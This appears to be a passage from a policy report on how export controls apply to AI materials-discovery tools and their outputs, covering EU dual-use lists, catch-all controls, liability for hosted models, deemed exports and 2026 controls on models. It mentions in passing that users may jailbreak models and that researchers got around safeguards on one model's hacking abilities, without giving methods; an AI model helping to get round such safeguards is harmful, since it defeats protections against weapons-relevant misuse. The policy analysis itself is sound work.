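Performance clauses, which cover any material that exceeds a set threshold, stay up to date longest. The one for explosives covers a new compound as soon as somebody makes one that exceeds the threshold, without any change to the list. But such a clause works well only for a property that few civilian products have. Strength is a poor candidate because makers of turbines and aircraft also want strong materials.

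Family descriptions are more common for chemicals. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025), which sets out the full EU dual-use list as of November 2025, has one entry with 90 numbered lines for individual ingredients of chemical weapons. Another entry describes families, including any chemical in which a phosphorus atom is bonded to a single small carbon group of a stated kind, unless another entry already covers it. Nobody has made most of the molecules that fit such a description, but exporters would still need a licence for them.

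Broad families also include harmless chemicals, so the EU list makes exceptions. The entry exempts Fonofos, an insecticide, as well as consumer goods in retail packaging and sufficiently dilute mixtures. The required dilution depends partly on whether the receiving country has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, information a design tool would not have.

Most generated materials probably fall under no list entry, and most of those, such as a slightly better battery electrode, don't need to be controlled. But a material can be absent from the lists either because officials decided it was harmless or because they have never considered anything like it, and a threshold screen would return the same result in both cases.

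| Legal position of a new material | What decides whether exporters need a licence | What a screen could report |
|---|---|---|
| A performance clause covers it | Measured performance | Predicted performance next to the threshold |
| A family description covers it | Composition or structure, often with form or use | Whether the composition or structure fits |
| No entry covers it | What the exporter knows, suspects or learns from officials about its use | Only that no entry seems to apply |

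### Catch-all controls

Governments address the gaps in their lists mainly through catch-all controls, which require a licence for an unlisted item because of its intended use. Kenya's *The Strategic Goods Control Bill, 2026* (2026) uses the term "end-use control", which it defines as controls over any item, software or technology that is not on the national list, based on concerns about weapons of mass destruction, their means of delivery, or military use.

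The EU's version, in Article 4 of its dual-use regulation, depends on how much the exporter knows. If the authorities tell an exporter that an unlisted item may be meant for a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon, or for a missile to carry one, the exporter needs a licence. An exporter who already knows of such a use must tell the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence. Member states can also require one when the exporter only has grounds for suspicion. According to the European Commission (2026), the Belgian regions of Flanders and Wallonia do this, under decrees of December 2025 and February 2014 respectively.

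None of these rules mentions a physical property. The same kilogram of powder may need a licence for one buyer but not for another, so no prediction about the powder can determine whether a sale needs a licence.

An exporter usually knows the buyer's name and address, the quantity ordered and the delivery route, and can ask whether the order makes sense for the buyer's stated business. A materials-discovery tool may receive only three elements and a target value. There may not be a buyer yet, since nobody has made the material. The operator of a hosted service knows a little more, such as who holds the account and perhaps what the user told a chatbot about the project.

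If a screen treated every unlisted material as a possible catch-all case, it would flag nearly everything. It seems more promising for officials to supply the missing knowledge, since they sometimes have intelligence about buyers that no company has. *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2021) mentions intelligence as one basis for stopping suspicious goods in transit. A government worried about a particular user could presumably use intelligence in a similar way to warn the operator of a hosted tool. But the existing rules deal with exports, and someone still searching for a material may have nothing to export.

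The 2021 regulation also has a narrower catch-all for unlisted cyber-surveillance items that buyers might use for repression or serious human rights violations. It specifies both a type of product and a harmful use, so companies that sell other things can ignore it. The regulation's preamble also commits member states to share information about technical developments in cyber-surveillance. A similar rule for unlisted energetic materials, for example, would reduce the number of people who had to ask about end use. Those people would still have to find out how the buyer planned to use the material, which a design tool could not do for them.

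### How long the EU list takes to catch up

Officials can also close a gap by writing a new entry. In the EU, the Commission does this roughly once a year by replacing Annex I, the common list of dual-use items. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, then have two months to object.

The table shows the last two updates. The dates for 2026 come from Bollhalder (2026), in *EU-Dual-Use-Kontrollliste*, and from AEB.

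| Step | 2025 update | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Regimes agree changes | During 2024 | During 2025 |
| Commission adopts the new list | 8 September 2025 | 14 September 2026 |
| Official Journal publishes it | 14 November 2025, as Regulation 2025/2003 | 19 November 2026, as Regulation 2026/2288 |
| New list takes effect | 15 November 2025 | 20 November 2026 |

According to the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821*, the regime documents behind the first of these updates are dated between 14 March and 5 December 2024. The changes therefore took 11 to 20 months to become EU law, and the two-month objection period accounts for only a small part of that time.

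The 2026 update was no quicker. The changes Wassenaar members agreed in December 2025 took effect in the EU nearly a year later. In October, Britain's Export Control Joint Unit gave notice that the government planned to adopt the changes from the same round in early December 2026, subject to approval by ministers and Parliament.

This delay comes after the regimes have agreed to list a material. Before that, someone has to notice the material, propose an entry and persuade the other governments, which can take much longer.

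In 11 months, one graphics processor running MatterGen could generate about four million structures. Comparing that output with the pace of list updates somewhat exaggerates the lists' weakness, because almost none of those structures would matter for weapons, and making and processing the few that did would also be slow. The delay in updating the lists matters most for materials that a laboratory can already make, and automated laboratories could increase the number of such materials.

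### What the new entries cover

Entry 1C513, which the EU added in November 2025, shows how officials describe a growing family of materials. It covers powders of two kinds of metal if their surfaces have been modified with "inoculants" and an older entry, 1C002, does not already apply.

One of the two kinds is high-entropy alloys, which the entry defines as having at least five main metallic elements from a list of fifteen, each making up 5% to 35% of the atoms. The fifteen include common metals such as iron, nickel and aluminium. The other kind is the refractory metals niobium, molybdenum, tungsten and tantalum, and their alloys. Refractory metals have very high melting points. Inoculants are additives that make a solidifying metal form more and smaller crystal grains, which prevents defects.

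There are 3,003 ways to choose five elements from fifteen, without counting different proportions. The entry therefore covers many alloys that nobody has made, and officials will not have to amend it each time a laboratory reports a new one.

The composition test also suits MatterGen much better than the carbon limit for maraging steel does. A generated cell of 20 atoms can contain four atoms of each of five elements, or 20% each, which is well within the range. Software could apply the test without making any predictions.

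The screen cannot apply the rest of the entry, because a generated crystal is neither a powder nor treated with an inoculant. It could report only that someone might turn the alloy into a controlled product. High-entropy alloys are a popular research subject, so most people who saw that message would be doing ordinary metallurgy.

1C513 has no performance threshold either, so it covers weak alloys as well as strong ones, and a screen based only on predicted properties would miss it. The reason for the control seems to be manufacturing. The University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* (2025) groups these powders with 3D printing systems for metals, and the same update added an entry for additive manufacturing equipment (3D printers).

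The 2026 update extends this approach. According to AEB, it adds equipment for additive manufacturing with energetic materials, equipment for making silicon carbide fibres, and a ceramic powder for high-temperature uses.

Controls on equipment can partly make up for gaps in the lists of materials. A company needs a licence to export a machine for 3D printing explosives, whether the buyer plans to use a listed compound or a new one that no list covers. But these controls work only if the buyer needs that machine and has to import it, and they give a screening tool no entry to compare with a generated structure.

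### The 500 series and the loss of consensus

The number 513 also shows that this entry did not come from a regime. In EU codes, the first digit after the letter usually indicates where a control came from. For example, 1C002 comes from Wassenaar, 1C116 from the missile regime, 1C216 from the Nuclear Suppliers Group, 1C350 from the Australia Group and 1C450 from the Chemical Weapons Convention. The EU uses the 500s for controls that its member states agreed among themselves when a regime could not agree on them.

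The regimes decide by consensus, so a single government can block a change. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* (2025), Russia has blocked updates in the Wassenaar Arrangement since 2022. Members still agreed on some changes in December 2024 and December 2025, but they could not agree to control some items that most of them wanted to, and several governments put those items on national lists instead.

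This left the EU with a legal problem, because the 2021 regulation says that updates to the common list should be in line with commitments that the member states or the EU have accepted in the regimes or under treaties. The EU itself belongs only to the Australia Group and is an observer in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, as the European Commission noted in a July 2026 report. It therefore depends mostly on the commitments its member states accept.

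In January 2024 the Commission called in a White Paper for a way to add items that a few regime members had blocked and the rest supported. According to Mondaq's *EU updates dual use export control list*, the Commission suggested using its existing power to amend the list. On 23 May 2025, the member states told the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". The Commission then added the items. Treating these as regime commitments is slightly strained, because the regime as a whole never agreed to them, but it gave the EU a common rule instead of differing national ones.

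It was also fairly quick, with less than six months between the member states' message and the new list, not counting the years in which the proposals were stuck. The 2025 summary shows additions under 16 different codes in the 500s, from quantum computers to chip-making equipment. Only four of the codes are for materials, three of them in the electronics category. Bollhalder writes that the 2026 update again includes EU controls that go beyond the regimes.

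The drawback is that countries' lists diverge. A control that only some countries apply does less to keep an item from a determined buyer, and it puts those countries' exporters at a disadvantage. When the EU set up its current system in 2021, it expected governments to follow any joint response to a new technology by seeking equivalent controls in the regimes. Those controls are harder to get while a member is blocking them.

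EU member states also still have their own control lists. Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) reports that the Commission published a new collection of them in July 2026. A member state can require a licence for an item on another state's list, even if its own list doesn't include that item. A developer screening for the EU would therefore need the common list, the national lists, and a record of which countries apply each other's entries.

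### Precedents from chemistry and biology

The Chemical Weapons Convention has faced the same problem for longer. In March 2018, attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a Novichok nerve agent that was not on the treaty's schedules. In November 2019 the treaty's members agreed to add new families of nerve agents, and the change took effect in June 2020. It was the first change to the schedules since the treaty came into force in 1997. Jogalekar (2025), in *The Sarin shortcut*, counts 27 months from first use to listing.

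The attack was illegal despite the delay, because the treaty defines a chemical weapon mainly by purpose. It bans any toxic chemical that somebody intends to use as a weapon, listed or not. For routine work, its schedules list the chemicals that governments have to declare and inspectors check. Export law similarly combines catch-all controls with control lists. In both cases, a gap in the list weakens the routine checks.

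The 40,000 toxic candidates that Urbina and colleagues generated in 2022 showed how quickly gaps in the lists could multiply. Jogalekar is confident that more than a few of these molecules are missing from the schedules and would be at least as toxic as VX, a known nerve agent. Jogalekar is very likely right about the schedules, but the toxicity claim rests on predictions, since the molecules were only computer designs and nobody tested their toxicity.

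Biology has moved further towards checking what a sequence would do as well as what it resembles. Companies that make DNA to order traditionally compared each order with sequences from listed pathogens and toxins. Wittmann and colleagues (2025), whose work is part of this shift, found that screening software could miss AI-redesigned versions of hazardous proteins, and that updating the software greatly improved detection.

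The DNA case is encouraging but may not carry over well to materials. A redesigned protein usually has to keep roughly the same shape as the original to work, which gives software something to recognise, whereas a new alloy can match the strength of a listed one without resembling it. DNA companies also inspect customers' orders, while a materials tool produces far more candidates than anyone will ever order.

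### Should rules target effects instead of structures?

Writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Jogalekar likewise argues that regulators should put "function first", judging a chemical by its biological effects. The treaty's lists describe molecules by their two-dimensional structure and chemical class, and governments update them through international consensus, often after someone has been harmed. Software can now estimate the toxicity of molecules that nobody has made, and Jogalekar wants regulators to use the same kind of software.

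Some of the proposals would have the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, maintain "living lists" that grow as models predict new threats. The OPCW would collect laboratory data from many sources and tag any compound whose effect on a particular enzyme exceeded a threshold. It would also test new AI models, perhaps with early access to unrestricted versions. Jogalekar asks that all this respect users' privacy and leave room for legitimate research, including by nonproliferation specialists.

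OPCW reports in 2023 and 2025 discussed software that predicts the toxicity of molecules that have not yet been made. In 2025, the OPCW also began working with four academic institutions on AI predictions of possible chemical weapons.

The main difficulty with rules based on effects is that exporters would find it harder to know what the law requires. A shipping clerk can look up a name, and a chemist can usually tell whether a molecule belongs to a family, but finding out whether it has a certain effect requires running a laboratory test or trusting a model, and two models may disagree. A company could export a chemical in good faith and learn the next year that an improved model puts it over the limit.

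Regulators could reduce the uncertainty by naming an official method. The propellant entries already do something like this for theoretical specific impulse, but that calculation rests on well-understood physics and chemistry. A toxicity model is fitted to data and changes each time somebody retrains it, so an official version would either go out of date or change what the law covers with each update.

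Predictions can also be wrong. The *ChemGuard-MS* test was small, but its disappointing result is a reason to want better evidence before penalizing anyone because of a predicted effect.

Nerve agents work by blocking an enzyme called acetylcholinesterase, and so do several dementia drugs and many insecticides. A threshold for that one effect would flag some useful medicines even if every measurement were correct. Regulators would need further tests to distinguish these medicines from weapons, and each test would add its own errors.

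Exporters can obey a list only if they can read it, but publishing a list of molecules that models predict will act like nerve agents would also help people seeking chemical weapons. A confidential list could help inspectors and perhaps the operators of screening software, but it could not be the legal basis for requiring a licence from everyone else.

These objections are strongest if the predicted effect is itself the legal test. Much of what Jogalekar proposes is milder, since a tag would start an inquiry in which people examine the evidence. A wrong prediction would waste an official's time rather than make someone a criminal. Predicted effects seem well worth using this way.

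A control list can also use effects to narrow what it covers. The EU's entry on genetic material covers any gene specific to a listed virus. For listed bacteria and fungi, it covers only genes that are a significant hazard to health or could "endow or enhance pathogenicity", meaning that they would probably make an organism more useful for deliberately causing disease. This test excludes most of the harmless genes, and exporters have to judge effects only for genes from the listed bacteria and fungi.

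For structural materials, regulating by effect would mean a performance clause that names no material family, such as one covering any metal above a certain strength. This would close the gap for new alloys, but it would also cover products from many civilian industries and require exporters to test materials that they now clear by name. The European Commission's *Open Public Consultation and Call for Evidence* is gathering evidence for an evaluation of the whole dual-use regulation, and supporters of such clauses can argue for them there.

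A developer could try a weaker version without any change in the law by applying the thresholds for listed families to unlisted materials as well. A new alloy with a predicted strength above the maraging steel threshold would then prompt a closer look even though it isn't a maraging steel. The tool should display a clear notice that no list entry applies and that the check is the developer's own. The check would need a tool that can predict strength, and it would produce even more false alarms than the ordinary screen, so it makes sense only for the few candidates that somebody intends to make.

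## Who is responsible for an output and who would run the screen

Export controls cover not only goods but also technology, meaning information needed to develop, produce or use a listed item. Sending abroad a file that describes a material could therefore require a licence, even if nobody has made the material yet. If a materials-discovery tool's output can count as technology, a company could break the law just by showing it to the wrong user, which would give the company a strong reason to pay for a screen.

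### When information about a material is controlled

Information about a controlled material is controlled only if it is "required" for "achieving or exceeding the controlled performance levels, characteristics or functions" of a listed item, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's guide *Regulating transfers of AI algorithms, training data and models*.

The word "required" excludes many things that are merely helpful. A metallurgy textbook, for example, helps anyone who makes strong steel, but it isn't what takes a particular steel past 1,950 MPa. SIPRI similarly argues that basic machine-learning algorithms have so many uses that they usually wouldn't count as "required", even if the finished model did.

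The test also applies to the tools. 3PB's *AI and Intellectual Property*, an article from a British barristers' chambers, concludes that a model can be controlled technology only if it meets a listed specification or conveys information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. MatterGen probably does neither, and anyone can download it anyway. The article also warns that a tool for sustainable energy materials can inadvertently generate outputs relevant to weapons. A general-purpose model could therefore produce controlled outputs without being controlled itself.

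### The argument that US rules already cover outputs

Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* makes the fullest case that existing US law covers what AI systems produce. The State Department's ITAR control "technical data" about arms, and the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) control "technology" for dual-use goods. Both define the information by what people can do with it, regardless of its source, so a schematic for a missile guidance system has the same legal status whether an engineer drew it or a chatbot generated it.

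Other lawyers read the rules similarly. JD Supra's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies* says the law classifies training data by its informational content, regardless of file type.

The Law Reform Institute, a US organisation that works on export controls and AI policy, tested whether this matters in practice. It worked with an expert who had analysed such cases for the State Department, and put questions about several categories of arms to publicly available models from four leading US developers. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled technical data in at least one category. The testers asked straightforward questions and did not try to trick the models.

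As Just Security acknowledges, this was a proof of concept. Nobody manufactured anything to check whether the answers were accurate, and there is no figure for how often the models produced controlled data. The institute also keeps the categories secret to avoid providing a roadmap, which is reasonable but means outsiders can't tell whether any of the answers concerned materials. The tests covered general-purpose models, and an answer about how to build a device is quite different from a list of atomic coordinates. However, models have improved quickly, and the same questions would probably get more accurate answers today.

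### Who the exporter is

Export penalties fall on the exporter, which the EAR defines as the person in the United States with the authority to "determine and control" what leaves the country. When an engineer emails drawings to a factory overseas, the exporter is the engineer or the engineer's employer.

If somebody in China obtains controlled data from an American chatbot, that person is the recipient, but it is less obvious who the exporter is. Just Security concludes that it is most plausibly the company that developed the model, runs it and gave the user access. Civil violations carry strict liability, so the government doesn't have to show that the company meant to export anything. The company could still be liable even if the user jailbroke the model.

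On this reasoning, a company that hosts a materials-discovery tool would be the exporter of any controlled output it showed to a user abroad. The company could object that the user chose the elements and target value, and that nobody at the company saw the result. Under strict liability, this objection seems more likely to reduce a penalty than to prevent one. If an American user then emailed the same structure to a foreign supplier, the user would be the exporter in that second transfer.

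The company also has to know who the user is. In Just Security's example, sending information to a Canadian in Canada may need no licence, giving it to a South African in the United States may need one, and sending it to a Russian in Russia may be illegal. Even a perfect threshold screen would resolve only part of the legal question, because the answer also depends on the user's nationality and location, and users can misstate both.

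### Is a new structure "published"?

Both the EAR and the ITAR exclude information that is already public, which probably covers most of what chatbots write about materials. But the exclusion fits newly generated structures badly, because a model can combine scattered facts into something that no single source contains, and a reply to one user is not legally a publication. The ITAR exclusion is also narrower. It covers only information released through certain channels, such as bookshops, libraries and university research that is ordinarily published, whereas the EAR exclusion covers information on any website open to the public.

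Generative models make this worse, because their developers advertise how many of their outputs are new. Novelty is also hard to establish. MatterGen's developers used matching software that missed a compound chemists had known since 1971. If governments had controlled that compound, a lawyer relying on the software would have treated public information as new. The opposite mistake, treating a new structure as a known one, could lead to an unlicensed export.

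The best counter-argument for materials science is that export controls exclude fundamental research, which is broadly research that scientists intend to publish. Much of the work with these tools is done at universities and published in journals. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, note that a company's proprietary information and confidential test results generally don't qualify for the exclusion. The same crystal structure could therefore be free of controls in a university group and controlled in a company that wants to patent it, although the danger is identical. The operator of a hosted tool usually doesn't know which kind of user it has.

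### Is a bare composition "required" technology?

No government appears to have said publicly whether a composition or crystal structure alone meets the "required" test, so the answer has to come from the wording of each entry.

The case is strongest for explosives. Their performance depends mainly on the substance, so the structure of a compound that exceeds the thresholds is arguably the information that makes the performance possible. But the entry covers real substances, and a prediction may be wrong, in which case the structure is not required for achieving that performance.

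The argument is much weaker for maraging steel. The steel's strength depends on heat treatment, so a list of elements leaves out what a manufacturer most needs to know. The argument would be stronger if the output also gave the treatment that brings the steel past the threshold.

Entries without a performance test give the oddest results. A compound's formula alone can show that it meets the hafnium entry, so a literal reading of the rules might cover a company's unpublished file describing a new form of the hafnium oxide used in chips. Officials are unlikely to want licence applications for these files, but a cautious company lawyer might still ask for a licence.

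It is also unclear whether an untested candidate is useful enough to fall under the rules. Information about a compound that nobody can make is not required to produce it. However, the rules also cover design research, which comes before production, so a failed candidate isn't necessarily exempt.

A crystal structure alone will probably rarely count as controlled technology. The risk grows as a tool adds information, such as how to make, treat and shape the material. A language-model agent that supplies all of this is a better target for screening than the crystal generator it calls.

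A tool's training data can also matter. Lexpert's *The anatomy of AI export-controlled projects*, written for Canadian lawyers, warns that a model trained on controlled technical information may reproduce or combine that information in its answers. A defence company that retrained a materials model on its own confidential measurements would face this risk even if the original model was harmless.

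### Objections to treating an answer as an export

In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says that companies have widely relied on these opinions. It adds that Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS didn't already have it.

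This objection is valid for a company that merely lets foreigners use its model. But the opinions assume that no technology is transferred, and Just Security claims that the model's answer can itself be technology. For a materials tool, the dispute therefore still depends on whether the structure was "required".

The US Constitution may impose another limit. Mark and Scher (2025) say in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, may give some protection to a model's algorithms or outputs. Any such protection would presumably be easier to claim for a written explanation than for a file of coordinates.

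A more practical objection is that foreign users can go elsewhere. If a Chinese or open-weight model gives the same answer, restricting the American model loses its developer customers and protects nobody. Under the EAR, BIS can relax controls on items that are available abroad, but officials assess foreign availability one item at a time, and a generative model can produce a thousand new items in an afternoon.

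### Deemed exports inside laboratories

Under the US deemed export rule, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States is legally an export to that person's country. An American chemist who shows a controlled structure to a British colleague at the next desk may have exported it to Britain.

This rule could affect a large share of the people who build and test AI systems. Lawfare, an online publication on national security law, reports that up to 70% of technical staff at the leading US AI laboratories were born abroad, though some of them are now US citizens, whom the rule does not affect. Developers also tend to use new models internally before adding all the safeguards, so employees may see outputs that the public never would.

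Laboratories' standard answer to this problem is a technology control plan, which universities and defence contractors have used for years. Under a good plan, according to Just Security, an AI developer would log how staff use internal models, screen personnel, secure the data, train employees in export law and audit the results.

A control plan works well when a laboratory knows which projects are sensitive, but a materials group that generates thousands of structures doesn't know in advance which ones might be. If the group restricted access to every flagged structure until someone checked it, foreign colleagues would lose access to a great many harmless materials for each controlled one. It seems better to restrict access only when the group decides to make a flagged material or work out how to process it.

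### Export law can get in the way of safety testing

Someone has to test a screen before anyone can rely on it, and the tests may involve controlled technology. Bloomfield and colleagues describe this problem in biology, where developers ask experts to test whether a model could help with biological weapons, and many of the best experts are foreign. The prompts, the model's answers and the final report may all be controlled, so sharing any of them with a foreign tester could need permission.

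Getting permission under export controls for a single project can take a month or more, but developers want to finish testing within weeks. They can wait, leave out foreign experts or risk breaking the law. In October 2025, OpenAI told the White House that export controls were among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing" and asked for a general authorisation.

The EAR require no licence to share certain biological technology with nationals of Australia Group countries. The ITAR are harder to satisfy because their exemptions for close allies exclude biological agents. Both agencies can issue authorisations that last several years. A separate rule bars US persons from helping with biological weapons anywhere in the world. Bloomfield and colleagues think this rule shouldn't apply to honest testing, but they want BIS to confirm that.

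They propose written guidance and a narrow exemption for approved organisations that screen their staff, keep records and undergo regular audits. They also point out that fear of liability under export law gives developers a reason to test their models before release. Two of the three writers work at the Law Reform Institute, so their agreement with the Just Security article isn't independent support.

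Testing a threshold screen for materials would raise the same difficulty. To measure how many controlled materials the screen misses, testers need examples above the thresholds, with reliable values. A set of explosives from published papers would probably be exempt, but it wouldn't test how the screen handles new compounds, and a set of new compounds might be controlled. Bloomfield and colleagues want their exemption extended to chemical, radiological and nuclear tests, but conventional explosives would presumably need separate treatment.

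### Who could run a screen

There are at least four candidates, and they see different things.

| Who runs the screen | What it knows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Developer hosting the tool | Every request and output, and the account behind them | What the user will make, and in what form |
| Cloud laboratory or manufacturer | The exact material, the customer, the quantity and sometimes measured properties | Anything made elsewhere |
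| University or company | Its own staff, their nationalities, projects and funding | Everyone outside it |
| Government | Intelligence about buyers, and how officials interpret the lists | Most outputs, unless somebody sends them in |

The developer can act earliest and, if Just Security is right about liability, has the most to lose. But it also has the most flags to review. The million outputs in the earlier example produced 10,094 flags. Just Security says that a proper export-control determination typically takes an expert hours. At two hours per flag, reviewing them all would take one person about twelve years. No developer will pay for that, so a hosted screen would have to leave most flags as notices and log entries, without expert review.

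A cloud laboratory, which runs experiments for remote customers, would have far fewer materials to screen. Zeni and colleagues tried to make only four of their thousands of structures, and four materials are easy to check carefully. The laboratory also knows the sample's size and form, and may be able to measure the property itself. If it ships the finished sample abroad, it has the same undisputed duties as any other exporter. DNA manufacturers already screen orders at the equivalent point.

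Universities and companies are well placed to judge people because they know who is a foreign national and who pays for the research, which can determine whether ITAR applies. Many already have export-control officers. But an institution may be reluctant to slow down its own researchers, and SIPRI notes that some researchers don't realise they are exporters.

Governments could give the most authoritative answers, since they wrote the lists. IAPS argues that automating export classification would give BIS experience building its own AI tools. BIS could in principle also offer a service that developers' software could query. Companies would dislike sending details of unpatented materials to a government, and foreign companies would probably refuse.

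The government can also act without screening everyone. *Don't Forget the Catch-All*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explains that under US catch-all controls, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can impose a licence requirement just by informing a company, even orally. A warning about one suspicious customer may be more useful to a developer than thousands of screening flags.

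These roles can be combined. Developers could log flags and show notices, laboratories could do the careful check, and officials could publish the software version of the lists so that everyone applies the same tests. Just Security recommends strict expectations for the most sensitive technologies and looser ones for ordinary dual-use goods, because no filter will catch everything. That seems right for materials too, since the list entries range from explosives to nickel powder.

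### Open-weight tools move the checks to later steps

None of this helps much when users run the model on their own computers. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, but "only at the right chokepoints". For materials, the obvious chokepoints are access to equipment, ingredients and laboratories.

Publishing the weights also changes who is responsible. Just Security leaves open-weight models out of its analysis, but its reasoning suggests that a developer that cannot see or stop an output does not control where it goes. If a user generates a structure on a computer in the same country, nothing has been exported until the user sends it to somebody.

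Microsoft might be liable if a foreign user obtained a controlled structure from its hosted version of MatterGen, but probably not if the same user generated the same structure with a downloaded copy. The law would then be stricter on the hosted version, even though that is the one somebody could screen. Strict liability for hosted materials tools could lead developers to release the weights instead, or not to offer the tools at all.

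Regulators could try to restrict the weights instead, but it is too late to do this for a model like MatterGen, and requiring a licence to publish weights would raise the free-speech problem again. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but wants any licensing system to include First Amendment protections either way. Screening at the laboratory or factory avoids most of these problems, though it can't cover a weapons programme that has its own laboratory.

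### Controls on models in 2026

Governments have so far paid more attention to models than to outputs. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including the company's own foreign employees, could access its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The reported concern was that researchers had found a way around safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

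The restriction lasted 18 days. According to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026), the government allowed a limited set of vetted users to access Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Foreign Policy In Focus's *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an opinion article, reports that Anthropic had agreed to additional safeguards. Anthropic also changed its privacy policy to say it may collect users' citizenship and nationality.

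Mayer Brown calls the letter's legal basis novel. Before the letter, Commerce had apparently treated only weights or source code, not whole models, as controlled technology. The letter did not identify any controlled item for which the models were "required". One of Anthropic's customers sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. Commerce withdrew the controls, so the episode settles very little about the law, but it shows how disruptive a rule based on nationality is when the operator hasn't recorded nationality.

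In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rescinded rule, issued in January 2025, would have controlled the weights of advanced models but was never enforced. The new rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It restricts exports of advanced chips to overseas data centres that supply a lot of computing power to companies based in China and other listed countries. It hardly affects materials tools, since MatterGen runs on a single graphics processor. BIS does not appear to have published any general guidance on AI outputs.

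China distinguishes more clearly between access and export. On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its list of prohibited and restricted exports. The proposal excludes AI technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers. Exporters have to register transfers of the proposed technologies until the final list takes effect.

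A ministry spokesperson told Xinhua that installing a restricted model abroad would count as exporting technology, but that letting foreigners use it through an app or a programming interface would not (Xie and Huang 2026). In its June letter, Commerce took nearly the opposite position. The Chinese spokesperson was discussing the model and didn't say whether an individual answer could contain controlled technology.

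### Public or confidential criteria

Whoever runs a screen has to decide how much of it to reveal. Control lists are public. The Chinese ministry told CCTV News (2026) that most entries on its proposed list specify technical indicators, which give companies a clear boundary for compliance. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish the technical thresholds at which AI models concern it, instead of sending letters to individual companies.

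Public criteria also let outsiders find mistakes. The *Biosecurity Export Control Navigator*, an open database of 3,384 control-list entries, revealed that the EU's main list and a separate set of exclusions treat a group of animal diseases inconsistently. If a screen wrongly flagged a researcher's alloy, the researcher could likewise compare the flag with the control-list entry and show that the alloy belongs to a different family.

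Confidentiality is sometimes justified. The US nuclear agency had to protect its secrets when it helped Anthropic build a classifier for nuclear conversations, and the Law Reform Institute had its own reasons for withholding the categories it tested. But outsiders can't check either result. A user can't show that a refusal under a secret criterion was a mistake, and an operator that doesn't understand the criterion can't explain the refusal.

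Secrecy would achieve little for listed materials, because the main performance thresholds for explosives have been public since at least 1993. Secrecy is easier to justify for unlisted materials that worry officials, because naming one would draw attention to it.

It would be sensible to publish the thresholds, exemptions and measured error rates, but keep the most sensitive test examples confidential. Independent auditors could then examine those examples and report whether the error rates are right. Any auditors who were foreign nationals would need the kind of exemption that Bloomfield and colleagues propose for biosecurity testers.
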